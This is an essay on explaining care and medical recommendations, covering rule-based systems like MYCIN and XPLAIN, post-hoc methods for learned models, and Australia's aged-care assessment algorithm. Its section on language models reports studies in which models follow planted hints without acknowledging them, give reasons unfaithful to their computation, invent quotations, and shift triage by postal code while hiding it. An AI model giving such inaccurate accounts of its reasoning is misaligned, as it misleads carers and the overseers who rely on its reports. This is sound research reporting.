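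Clancey met the problem on a larger scale when he built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanations but found that they helped students little. When a user asked why MYCIN wanted a piece of information, it cited the rule that needed it. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host (someone with weakened defences). The user asked why, and MYCIN cited a rule for deciding whether the patient was immunosuppressed. Asked why again, it cited a rule for deciding whether the patient was taking corticosteroids, and then the rule that links corticosteroids to *E. coli*. Each answer was faithful, but the user could not learn from them that steroids weaken the immune response and so let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

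Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. This order often determined which question came first, so a student would have found no diagnostic strategy behind the sequence. Conditions could also serve purposes that a reader would not guess. A rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was over 17 so that the program would not ask whether a small child drinks, but a reader could mistake the age condition for part of the medical evidence.

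Leaving the reasons out of the rules was not careless, because a program can follow a rule without them. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. Someone who interviews an experienced nurse to write home care rules may therefore get good rules with poor explanations of why they are correct.

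Many rules need no further justification. For example, MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant. A home-care rule that alerts the daughter only when no carer is in the house is just as easy to accept. Clancey had difficulty with causal rules, which depend on some process in the body that the rule leaves out.

How much of the process to include depends on the listener. The reasons for the tetracycline rule soon lead to chemical bonding, but most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. Clancey concluded that a satisfying explanation connects the rule to an idea the listener already has. To demonstrate this, he wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. It explained the link between alcoholism and one kind of meningitis by stating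 that alcoholic patients have weak defences and can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs.

An explanation based on a familiar idea can be easy to understand, and can even lead people to the right answer, while giving them false grounds. Medical students learned to think of bacteria eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this account, although the sign is real and the phrase still helps people remember it.

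Grounds matter most when a case is unusual. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier report of Clancey's work, observes that an expert can break a rule in a non-standard situation by reasoning about its justification. If a child has a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline will treat, a doctor who knows that the drug is normally avoided because it stains children's teeth can decide to accept the staining, but one who knows only the rule cannot tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill the child. Similarly, a carer who can override a home system can do so sensibly only if she knows what the rule was meant to prevent.

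### Storing the reasons

Swartout's remedy was to record the reasons while writing the program. XPLAIN contained an automatic programmer, software that writes other software, and Swartout used it to rebuild major portions of the digitalis advisor. The automatic programmer drew on a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model held facts about causes. For example, low blood potassium, high blood calcium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. The domain principles described how to act on such facts. One principle was that if a finding in a patient causes a danger that more of the drug would also cause, the program should check for the finding and give less of the drug when it is present.

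The automatic programmer started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, such as anticipating a toxic reaction. It then matched the principle against the facts. Potassium and calcium both fitted, so it wrote a step for each. It kept the whole tree of goals and the principle behind every step.

When a physician asked why the program needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could look up the principle that had produced the question and fill in the facts. Its explanation was that low potassium and digitalis both make the same dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so the program would reduce the dose if potassium was low. For a physician, this explanation is faithful, gives grounds and can be understood.

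The stored reasons have limits. In one of Swartout's examples, a patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The causal facts support a reduction, but they don't show why the factor should be 0.8 and not 0.7. XPLAIN also could not show how much a recommendation mattered. If it advised at 11 p.m. that the next dose of digitalis should come in three hours, a nurse who followed the advice exactly would wake the patient at 2 a.m., although a few hours' difference is unimportant with this drug. Carers at home would often need to know how much a recommendation matters, because they fit recommendations around sleep, meals and their own jobs.

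Having to state reasons exposed a mistake in the old advisor, which treated myxedema as something that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, as low potassium does. When Swartout tried to derive that step from the domain model, myxedema did not combine with the other causes in the way the principle required. The medical literature then showed that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. A trace of the old program would have faithfully reported that it reduced the dose for myxedema, and few readers would have had reason to object.

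The same discipline might have exposed the flaw in ACCENT's early night-wandering rule, which reacted to any movement in the bedroom. The rule would have had to follow from the danger of getting lost or cold outdoors, and a walk to the toilet does not pose that danger.

A stored reason still reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it. Looking back in 1993, Clancey no longer regarded justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct. He preferred to call them design rationales, and wanted them to record what had gone wrong when the previous version was used. For the rule about the woman's door, such a rationale might read: "Added in March after a neighbour found her in the road at 2 a.m. The earlier rule woke her whenever she used the bathroom." Her daughter can check that against what she remembers, and can judge whether it still applies after a move to a ground-floor flat with an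 enclosed garden.

### What explanations do to users

Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether rule-based explanations help people who have to act on advice. They ran two experiments on software that advises people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual. Each experiment had 45 participants, split into groups that received rule-based explanations, example-based explanations or none. The participants did not have diabetes and imagined themselves as patients.

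The explanations compared the system's advice with an alternative. A rule-based explanation might be that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. An example-based explanation described two similar past situations, one in which the same advice proved correct and one in which different advice proved correct.

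The first experiment measured understanding. Participants saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then 30 new ones without it, for which they had to predict the advice and name the factor that decided it. The second experiment measured decisions, using advice that was right only two thirds of the time. During 18 practice rounds, participants learned after each decision whether they had chosen correctly. They then made 30 decisions while seeing the advice and explanations.

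| Outcome | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding factor | Better | No significant difference |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher | No significant difference |
| Following the advice, right or wrong | More often | More often |
| Making the correct decision | No significant difference | No significant difference |

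So rules helped people identify what the system had responded to, which is roughly what a faithful explanation should achieve, but they did not clearly help people predict what it would do next. Participants' own sense of understanding had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007) and only a weak, non-significant one with how well they identified the factor (r = 0.19).

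The result on following advice is the most worrying for home care, but it is fragile for rules. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one participant in the rule group who had followed the advice just a third of the time, and they report that this exclusion affected the outcome. The effect of examples was much clearer (p < 0.001). They had expected examples to persuade and rules to have little persuasive power.

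The lack of a difference in correct decisions is weak evidence too. Comparing two groups of 15 people gives only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Explanations may have moderately helped or harmed decisions without the experiment showing it.

The errors in the advice fit Clancey's diagnosis. In the second experiment, some of the system's rules had incorrect thresholds. For example, it lowered the dose when somebody planned more than 20 minutes of exercise, but the correct threshold was 17. A rule-based explanation could therefore state the system's threshold accurately while the advice was wrong for somebody planning an 18-minute walk. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that neither style improved decisions because both gave details of a single decision without the underlying rationale or causes. Their experiments did not test an explanation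 that gave these reasons, so it is unclear whether XPLAIN's kind of answer would have done better.

Following advice more often can be reasonable. Someone who followed all 30 pieces of advice would have been right 20 times, and rejecting some of them helps only if the rejected ones are mostly wrong. Over-reliance means accepting advice that one could have recognised as wrong. The daughter may be able to recognise wrong advice because she knows, for example, that a neighbour collects her mother's keys on Tuesdays. A fluent explanation does harm if it leads her to disregard that knowledge.

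Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), as summarised by van der Waa and colleagues, found that rule-based explanations helped people understand a system's behaviour, more so when they explained why the system had done something than why it had not done something else. This is a problem for home care, where a missed alert may be what a carer most needs explained.

### Trust, understanding and better decisions

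Developers have often wanted explanations so that people will accept their systems. Scott, Clancey and colleagues open *Methods for Generating Explanations* by arguing that both experts and people seeking advice are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Nunes and Jannach distinguish explanations that help users make better decisions from those that persuade them towards a particular choice. Both kinds can raise a carer's trust in a system, but the carer benefits from that added trust only if the system is trustworthy.

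Many studies measure attitudes. Bhattacharya and Stiglic (2023) built a dashboard that predicts a patient's risk of diabetes and shows nurses and physicians several kinds of explanation (*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*). Participants preferred the "data-centric" kind, which combines an explanation of the individual case with a wider overview. This finding can help a designer choose a display, but the preferred explanation may not lead to the best care. Trapp and Sadeghi also studied preferences when they compared causal and counterfactual explanations.

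Evidence from working care homes is more directly relevant. In one project, nursing home staff used a mobile app that recommended how to prioritise residents' calls and explained its recommendations. Its developers designed it with 12 residents and 4 professionals, then evaluated it with 12 participants after four months of use. They concluded that the app supported more accurate and efficient decisions, and that prompting staff to give feedback and add notes increased their confidence in it. With only 12 participants, any estimate of the benefit is rough, and the added confidence may have come as much from the chance to give feedback as from the explanations. The study is also not clearly a test of rules, because the system was probably a hybrid. The developers call it knowledge-based, but the tools they cite include a rule engine, random forests (a learned method that combines many decision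 trees) and a program for interpreting the output of such trees.

A more informative test for home care would give carers a month of night-time alerts, some of them false, and count the false alerts they acted on separately from the real ones they dismissed. A daughter who drove over after every alert would appear to trust the system completely and would miss no emergency, but she would be exhausted by the second week. An explanation would help her if it let her recognise false alerts, such as one triggered when her mother let in the cat, and stay in bed on those nights.

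## Why the reasons of a learned recommender are hard to state

A learned recommender, like a rule-based one, computes its output in exact steps, and software can record all of them. The record is as faithful as a rule trace, but the daughter could do almost nothing with it because it consists mostly of arithmetic on the model's parameters.

### Factors without meanings

Matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering, shows the problem in its simplest form. It gives each user *u* a short list of numbers, the vector *p*, and each item *i* another list of the same length, the vector *q*. The predicted fit is the dot product of the two:

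predicted fit = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + …

Training adjusts the vectors until their dot products are close to the ratings people have given. Each position in a vector is called a latent factor.

Suppose a care provider has ratings of its services from many families, and training with two factors gives the daughter the vector (2, 1), a day centre (1, 2) and a night sitter (2, 0.5). The night sitter gets the higher predicted rating, 4.5 against 4. The daughter and the sitter both have a 2 in the first factor, but training does not label the factors, so calling this one "worry about the nights" would be a guess.

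The ratings do not determine the factors uniquely, because rotating every vector by the same angle leaves all the predictions unchanged. One such rotation replaces each pair (*x*, *y*) with (0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, −0.8*x* + 0.6*y*).

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Day centre | (1, 2) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| Night sitter | (2, 0.5) | (1.6, −1.3) |
| Fit with day centre | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4.4 − 0.4 = 4 |
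| Fit with night sitter | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 3.2 + 1.3 = 4.5 |

In the original version, the sitter scores higher than the day centre on the first factor and lower on the second. The rotated version reverses both comparisons. No family's ratings could show which version is right, so "because of the first factor" is not a reason.

Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation*, say the reasons are hard to state because latent factors have no intuitive meaning. They add that users are unlikely to accept a higher predicted score as the reason an item was recommended. Older collaborative filtering compares people's ratings directly, so users can at least be told that similar users liked the item.

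### A vote among trees

Home care has few ratings to factorise. The *Digital Case Manager*, published in Germany in 2023, uses classifiers instead. A family carer who has suddenly become responsible for a relative answers 47 questions, for example about climbing stairs, awareness of the date and who already helps. The tool then picks from 17 next steps, such as occupational therapy, household help or no further action.

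Its developers could not get real care records because of data protection rules, so they generated artificial ones. Care experts wrote 28 cases about stroke, dementia and caregiving, filled in the questionnaire for each and recorded the steps they would recommend. The developers turned the cases into templates that allowed some answers to vary without changing the recommended steps, and experts reviewed the variations. A program then repeatedly picked a case at random, filled in answers that its template allowed, and attached the experts' steps. The final model learned from 1,000 care situations made this way.

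That model consists of random forests, whose trees vote on the output. Each of the 17 possible steps has its own forest of ten trees, making 170 trees in total. A single tree is easy to read. One path might lead to occupational therapy if the person needs help on the stairs and overlooks dangers such as a cooker left on. Training gives the trees different samples of the data, so another tree might reach the same step through questions about dressing and helpful neighbours.

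If seven of the ten trees vote for occupational therapy, the full explanation is seven different paths in favour and three against. A carer could read all ten, but no single path determined the recommendation, since it would be the same if any one of them were removed.

*Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) presents LionForests, a method that summarizes a random forest's vote using only as many trees' paths as it needs to guarantee the result. If 89 of 100 trees vote for an outcome, 51 of those paths are enough. The method looks for paths that share features and merges them into one rule. The forest's output cannot change while a person's values stay within the ranges in that rule.

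On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the guaranteed rules were still long and applied to few patients. Two other methods gave shorter rules, but these lacked the guarantee.

| Method | Average conditions per rule | Patients each rule covers | Covered patients who get the same output from the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionForests | 8.0 | 4.2% | 100% |
| One tree trained to imitate the forest | 3.4 | 21.0% | 96.3% |
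| CHIRPS, which finds conditions common to many paths | 2.3 | 33.9% | 97.6% |

The short rules nearly always hold, which is good enough for many purposes. Mollas and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on them with an invented bank customer. The bank's software approves the customer's loan and explains the decision with a rule that requires, among other things, an income of at least $1,000 a month. The customer's monthly pay then falls from $2,200 to $1,700, and the software refuses the loan even though the customer still meets the rule.

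The Digital Case Manager avoids this kind of mistake by giving no reasons. After the carer presses a button, a list of steps appears at the bottom of the page, with links to local providers. Adding good reasons would be difficult because the training data contain only answers and the experts' recommended steps. Training could not recover why an expert thought speech therapy would help. "Experts recommended this in a similar case" would be close to the truth, but the forest does not store the 28 cases, so the system could not show the carer the one that resembled hers.

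The explanation for the woman of 82 is also limited because none of the 47 questions covers whether the person goes out at night. An explanation that a service was recommended "because your mother wanders" would sound sensible to her daughter, but it would have to be false, since wandering was not among the recommender's inputs.

### Explaining a model from outside

Post-hoc methods avoid the problem of unreadable parameters by changing a model's inputs and recording the effect on its output. For example, a small invented forest might use two answers to score occupational therapy and recommend the therapy if the score is above 0.50.

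| Needs help dressing | Overlooks dangers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

The woman has both needs and scores 0.90.

**Feature attribution** divides the difference between her score and a baseline among her answers. With a baseline of 0.10, there are 0.80 points to divide. An answer's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount it adds to the score when the answers are added one at a time in every possible order. If dressing comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of 0.50. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.35. The danger answer adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45, and the two values add up to 0.80.

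For *n* answers, the value of answer *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

Here S stands for each possible set of the other answers, *v*(S) is the score when the model has only those answers, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the answers in S come before *i*. The 47 questions of the Digital Case Manager have about 141 trillion subsets, so software estimates the values or uses shortcuts. Mollas and colleagues describe one such shortcut, for tree ensembles, as faster and more accurate.

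Shapley values show how much each answer moved the score on average, but they do not show how the answers work together. A different forest, in which dressing always adds 0.35 and danger always adds 0.45, would have the same Shapley values. If the woman learned to dress herself, her score in that forest would fall to 0.55 and she would keep the recommendation, but in the forest in the table it would fall to 0.40 and she would lose it. The values also depend on what replaces a missing answer. Here it is "no", but software often uses other people's answers, which can give different values.

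**A local surrogate model** is a simple formula that imitates the complicated model near one case. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, creates variations of the case, records the model's score for each, gives more weight to the closer variations, and fits a weighted sum. Suppose the woman's own answers get a weight of 1, the two variations with one changed answer get ½ each, and the variation with both changed gets ¼. The best fit, with each need counted as 1 if present and 0 if not, is

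score ≈ −0.03 + 0.40 × (dressing) + 0.50 × (dangers)

This gives her 0.87, close to the true 0.90, but it gives a person with neither need a score below zero, which is impossible. If all four cases had equal weight, the two numbers would be 0.35 and 0.45, so the explanation depends partly on the weights a designer chose. The surrogate accurately describes a good approximation of the recommender, and the carer needs to know how good that approximation is before relying on it.

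To find a **counterfactual explanation**, software searches for a small change to the case that reverses the model's output, then confirms it by running the model on the changed case. For the woman, one such explanation is that the list would not have included occupational therapy if she could dress without help. Another is that it would not have included the therapy if she could recognise dangers. Both are true of the model. If the software shows only one, the daughter gets an incomplete explanation, and she might also read it as a hint about how to fill in the form.

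None of these methods justifies the recommendation. They can show that help with dressing raised the score, but not that occupational therapy helps people dress.

### Deleting the reasons a language model gives

A language model can take the same questionnaire and return a list of services with a fluent reason for each. Language models are very good at writing convincing reasons, but they generate them in the same way as the rest of their text, and nothing in that process forces the reasons to match the calculation behind the recommendation. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) draws on an older distinction between plausibility, which is how far an explanation convinces a reader, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's calculation.

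Researchers test faithfulness by changing a feature that the explanation cites and watching the output. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and cited the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer.

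One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts. Removing the jaw and palate findings did not change its answer, but removing the heart finding did. Three of the five concepts passed this test, a score of 0.6. Across all six models, only 23.3% of cited concepts passed. Symptoms, which are most of what a family carer can report, had the lowest pass rate, at 19.2%.

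A low score doesn't prove that a reason is false. A doctor who used four signs of the same illness would probably reach the same diagnosis from three. A reason can also pass the test by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points this out in arguing that existing tests suit these models poorly. This matters for the most surprising result of Bolla and colleagues, that cited concepts passed more often behind wrong answers (39.8%) than behind correct ones (21.2%). They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and add the reasons afterwards. But a model with low confidence in its answer may also change it after almost any edit.

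Results were similar for larger commercial models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions, blacking out the passage quoted in each reasoning step, one at a time. This changed the answer for about 10% of the steps. They treat this figure as a lower limit, since the method misses steps that matter only in combination.

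An unchanged prediction is harder to excuse when all the cited evidence is deleted at once. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), language models read the plans of 250 clinical trials and predicted whether each trial would be completed, quoting their evidence. When all the evidence it had cited was deleted, one model, deepseek-v4-flash, returned exactly the same probability for 37% of the plans. Other passages may have supported the same prediction, but in that case the model had cited the wrong passages or too few. Between 16% and 19% of the models' quotations did not appear in the plans.

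### Finding the reasons it leaves out

Deletion tests cannot reveal a cause that the explanation never mentions, so researchers look for such causes by adding or changing something in the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added to each question a line that named a wrong option as correct. The three models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and those of the other two models almost never did. If a daughter mentions that she thinks her mother belongs in a nursing home, a recommender might therefore repeat her opinion and present it as clinical reasoning.

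Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that influenced their answer. In 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test with 498 general and scientific questions on 12 openly downloadable models that write out their reasoning before answering. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so low rates are not inevitable. However, a keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are usually all a family carer sees. The exact rates also depend on the grader. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

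In the clearest health example, *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026), three models advised whether a patient with a two-week headache, blurred vision and nausea should go to an emergency room. The descriptions differed only in the patient's US postal code. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room for 75.1% of patients from poorer areas and 63.7% of those from richer areas. None of its 2,100 explanations mentioned the postal code, location, income or cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect, so the fault does not extend to language models in general.

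Each of those explanations listed real warning signs, and a patient reading one would have had no reason to doubt it. The effect appeared only when Wong compared hundreds of answers. An instruction to ignore where the patient lived cut the gap from 11.4 points to 5.8.

### Evidence that stated reasons help

A more favourable result comes from asking whether explanations help an observer predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed other language models a question and the tested model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer for a slightly different case. They made the prediction once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

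gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The 7,000 test cases included patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or recurring breast cancer. Models' own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that is hard to reconstruct from outside it.

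So stated reasons have some value but are not dependable. Between 5% and 15% of them misled all five predicting models about the new case. The predictors were also language models, and a tired carer may gain less from them. In the insulin experiments of van der Waa and colleagues, even rule-based explanations did not clearly help people predict the advice.

Faithfulness probably depends on the type of task too. According to work summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Models can make many care recommendations without writing out any reasoning, and the reasons they give for these may deserve the least trust. There is little direct evidence. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in clinical testing. Exam questions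 with one right answer are also a poor test of how a model chooses help at home.

### Acting without an explanation

Perhaps a carer should worry less about a recommender's reasons and more about its results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that doctors often rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Responding to Swartout's idea that a system should be able to justify its advice, London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often too incomplete for this. In such cases, he says, proof that a system gives accurate results can matter more than an account of how it reaches them.

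The explanation that bacteria eat glucose supports this argument somewhat, because the diagnostic sign worked even though the explanation was false. When people demand reasons, they can end up favoring the most persuasive explanation, whether or not it is true.

But the argument depends on real validation, which the *Digital Case Manager* doesn't have yet. Its reported accuracy of 99.33% comes from 300 artificial situations that the program generated from the same 28 cases as the training data. The test shows that the forest recognises variations of those cases. It doesn't show whether the advice suits real families, which the developers planned to study.

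Even if validation shows that a tool is right for 90 families in 100, the daughter cannot tell from that figure whether hers is one of the other ten. She may have misread a question about eating and ticked "external help completely needed". If the tool then proposes inpatient care, a faithful reason that cites the eating answer would let her find the mistake quickly.

Clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations more for some decisions than for others. One nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when software assigns a bed than when it diagnoses pneumonia that might be another lung disease. A doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink their own view, which is sensible if the explanation reflects how the software reached its answer but risky otherwise. Family carers may be less able to tell good advice from bad. In a study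 by Afolabi and colleagues, five doctors saw clear differences between the models' answers to real patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all the models about equally well.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. This preference is a weaker argument than the example of the daughter's misread question, because it doesn't show that anyone receives better care.

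Some of what a user needs to know doesn't require an account of the model's reasoning. Aspirin packets list who should not take the drug, which doctors learned by observing patients. The Digital Case Manager could carry a similar warning that it learned only from cases of stroke, dementia and caregiving. A family dealing with Parkinson's disease would find that warning more useful than 47 Shapley values.

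## When the rules are explicit but the person affected cannot check them

A written rule helps the daughter only if she can see it. An agency may have a complete record of the rules it applied to her mother's case and still send her mother a letter that states only a number of hours.

A system is explainable if somebody with access to its rules and records can work out why it produced an output. The person affected by that output needs more: the published rules, a record of the facts the software used about her, a plain account of how the rules led from those facts to the result, and a way to contest it. She can use the record to spot that an assessor ticked the wrong box. She or an adviser can use the rules to check that the software applied them properly, and the account shows which answers mattered. All of this is of little use to her unless somebody has the power to change the result.

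### How Australia sets a level of home support

In Australia, an assessor questions the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing help at home. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025) sets a quarterly budget for each level. The algorithm can instead direct people to a separate home support programme or classify them as ineligible. A second algorithm sets a person's priority for receiving Support at Home.

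The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the classification algorithm "rules-based". Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law give more detail. The questionnaire contains 11 clinically validated tools, including tests of mobility and cognition and a depression scale, and the assessor uses those that apply. The algorithm then works in three layers:

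1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. It considers how well the person's needs are already being met.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and support.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but leave out the third, which consists of regression equations. A regression equation multiplies each factor by a number, usually estimated from data, and adds up the results. The department says the whole algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments. So the IAT is probably a hybrid or, like Ontario's MAPLe, a set of rules shaped partly by data.

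An invented example shows why the missing numbers matter. Suppose the first two layers give the woman of 82 a score of 50, a recent fall adds 4, memory loss adds 7, and level 5 starts at 60. The assessor records the fall but skips the memory test because the woman chats easily. The woman scores 54 and gets level 4. With the memory loss she would score 61 and get level 5, so her daughter has good reason to object. If memory loss added only 5, the corrected score would be 59 and the level would stay the same. If the daughter knows only that memory loss is a "compounding factor", she can't tell whether an objection would change the level.

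### From a proposal to a decision

An official called an assessment delegate formally approves each person's level. Until November 2025, the algorithm's output could serve as a proposal. On 1 November 2025, when Support at Home and a new Aged Care Act began, the department told assessors they had to accept the output whenever they recommended ongoing home support. They could not, for example, raise a level 3 to a level 4. The department reasoned that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and leave no room to approve a different level.

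The override button stayed on the screen, and assessors may still use it to recommend a place in a care home or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The software prompts them for a reason, and the department planned to monitor the button's use and raise improper overrides with the assessors' employers. The same calculation had become a binding allocation because the rules about who could depart from it had changed, which could have happened without any change to the software.

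According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. That was about eighteen months before the change took effect. The evidence available then did not settle whether the algorithm was ready to decide alone. The department had collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry judged the data mainly for a system that would run alongside human funding assessments. It did not review the models, and it expressly did not assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also advised that a classification system should run for a time without directly affecting funding.

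The review found gaps that matter for someone with dementia. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either incontinence scale, so each scale had at most about 660 results. Taylor Fry thought this probably reflected who met the criteria for those scales, in which case it would not bias the results. But small groups still make it harder to estimate how much a factor should count.

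The department later collected far more data. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department said more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and the legislation.

### Who can correct what

Aged Care Minister Sam Rae argues that there has "always been human oversight", because a person carries out every assessment. That person controls the answers but not the level the algorithm calculates from them. An assessor who thinks the level is too low can check the answers. If they are all accurate, the assessor can raise the level only by recording something false, which would also corrupt the data the department uses to monitor the algorithm.

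The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department attributed wrong results to the assessors. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point". The department's explanation is plausible for some cases, such as a skipped memory test, but it cannot explain cases in which every answer is right and the rule fits the person badly.

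The remedies available from November 2025 suit some faults better than others.

| What went wrong | What the family needs to see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor recorded an answer wrongly | The recorded answers | Ask the delegate to request a correction within 42 days of the decision, or apply for a review within 28 days of the notice |
| The software applied the rules wrongly | The answers and the complete rules | Apply for a review within 28 days |
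| The software applied the rules correctly, but they do not fit the person | The answers, the rules and the reasons for them | Apply for a review, although the Rules still prescribe the level |

A reviewer who applies the same rules to the same answers should reach the same level. The right to a review may therefore help very little when a rule fits badly.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) criticises the wider arrangements for asserting rights. When the system fails to respect people's rights under the Act, their main recourse is to complain to a Complaints Commissioner after the harm has happened, which is a heavy burden for someone who is frail, traumatised or unable to manage a formal process. The Act's Statement of Rights binds only care providers. The government must follow a separate Statement of Principles when it designs the system,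 but the Act specifies no consequences if it doesn't. The Inspector-General adds that there is little public evidence for the reasoning behind the classifications, so a family that saw the entire algorithm might still not learn why a factor is given the weight it has.

### "Not a black box" and a "technological black box"

On 19 October 2025, two weeks before the override ended, a departmental official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official compared its transparency to that of the residential care funding algorithm, whose regression equations are also missing from the Rules.

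On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. Both descriptions can be true, because an official with the equations can calculate any result by hand, while a family without them has only the inputs and the output, much as it would with a neural network.

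The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes reports that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and that the law did not allow assessors to replace those results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme in which the government used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. One called for a route to review, plain-language explanations, and public access to business rules and algorithms, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

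The Ombudsman's short report *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) had already explained why agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. It appeared in September 2025, less than two months before the department required assessors to accept the IAT's output. In April 2026, the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

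The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman approved but left open whether independent experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. This is a good test of whether the published information is adequate, because an adviser who can enter a client's answers and get the official level can also find which answer would change that level. Most families would still need someone to do this for them and explain the result in plain language.

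The Ombudsman found that the tool had produced unfair outcomes (*Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes*, The Weekly Times, 2026), but did not test whether its results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Rae expected about half a million assessments in 2026, so a 1% error rate would mean about 5,000 wrong results.

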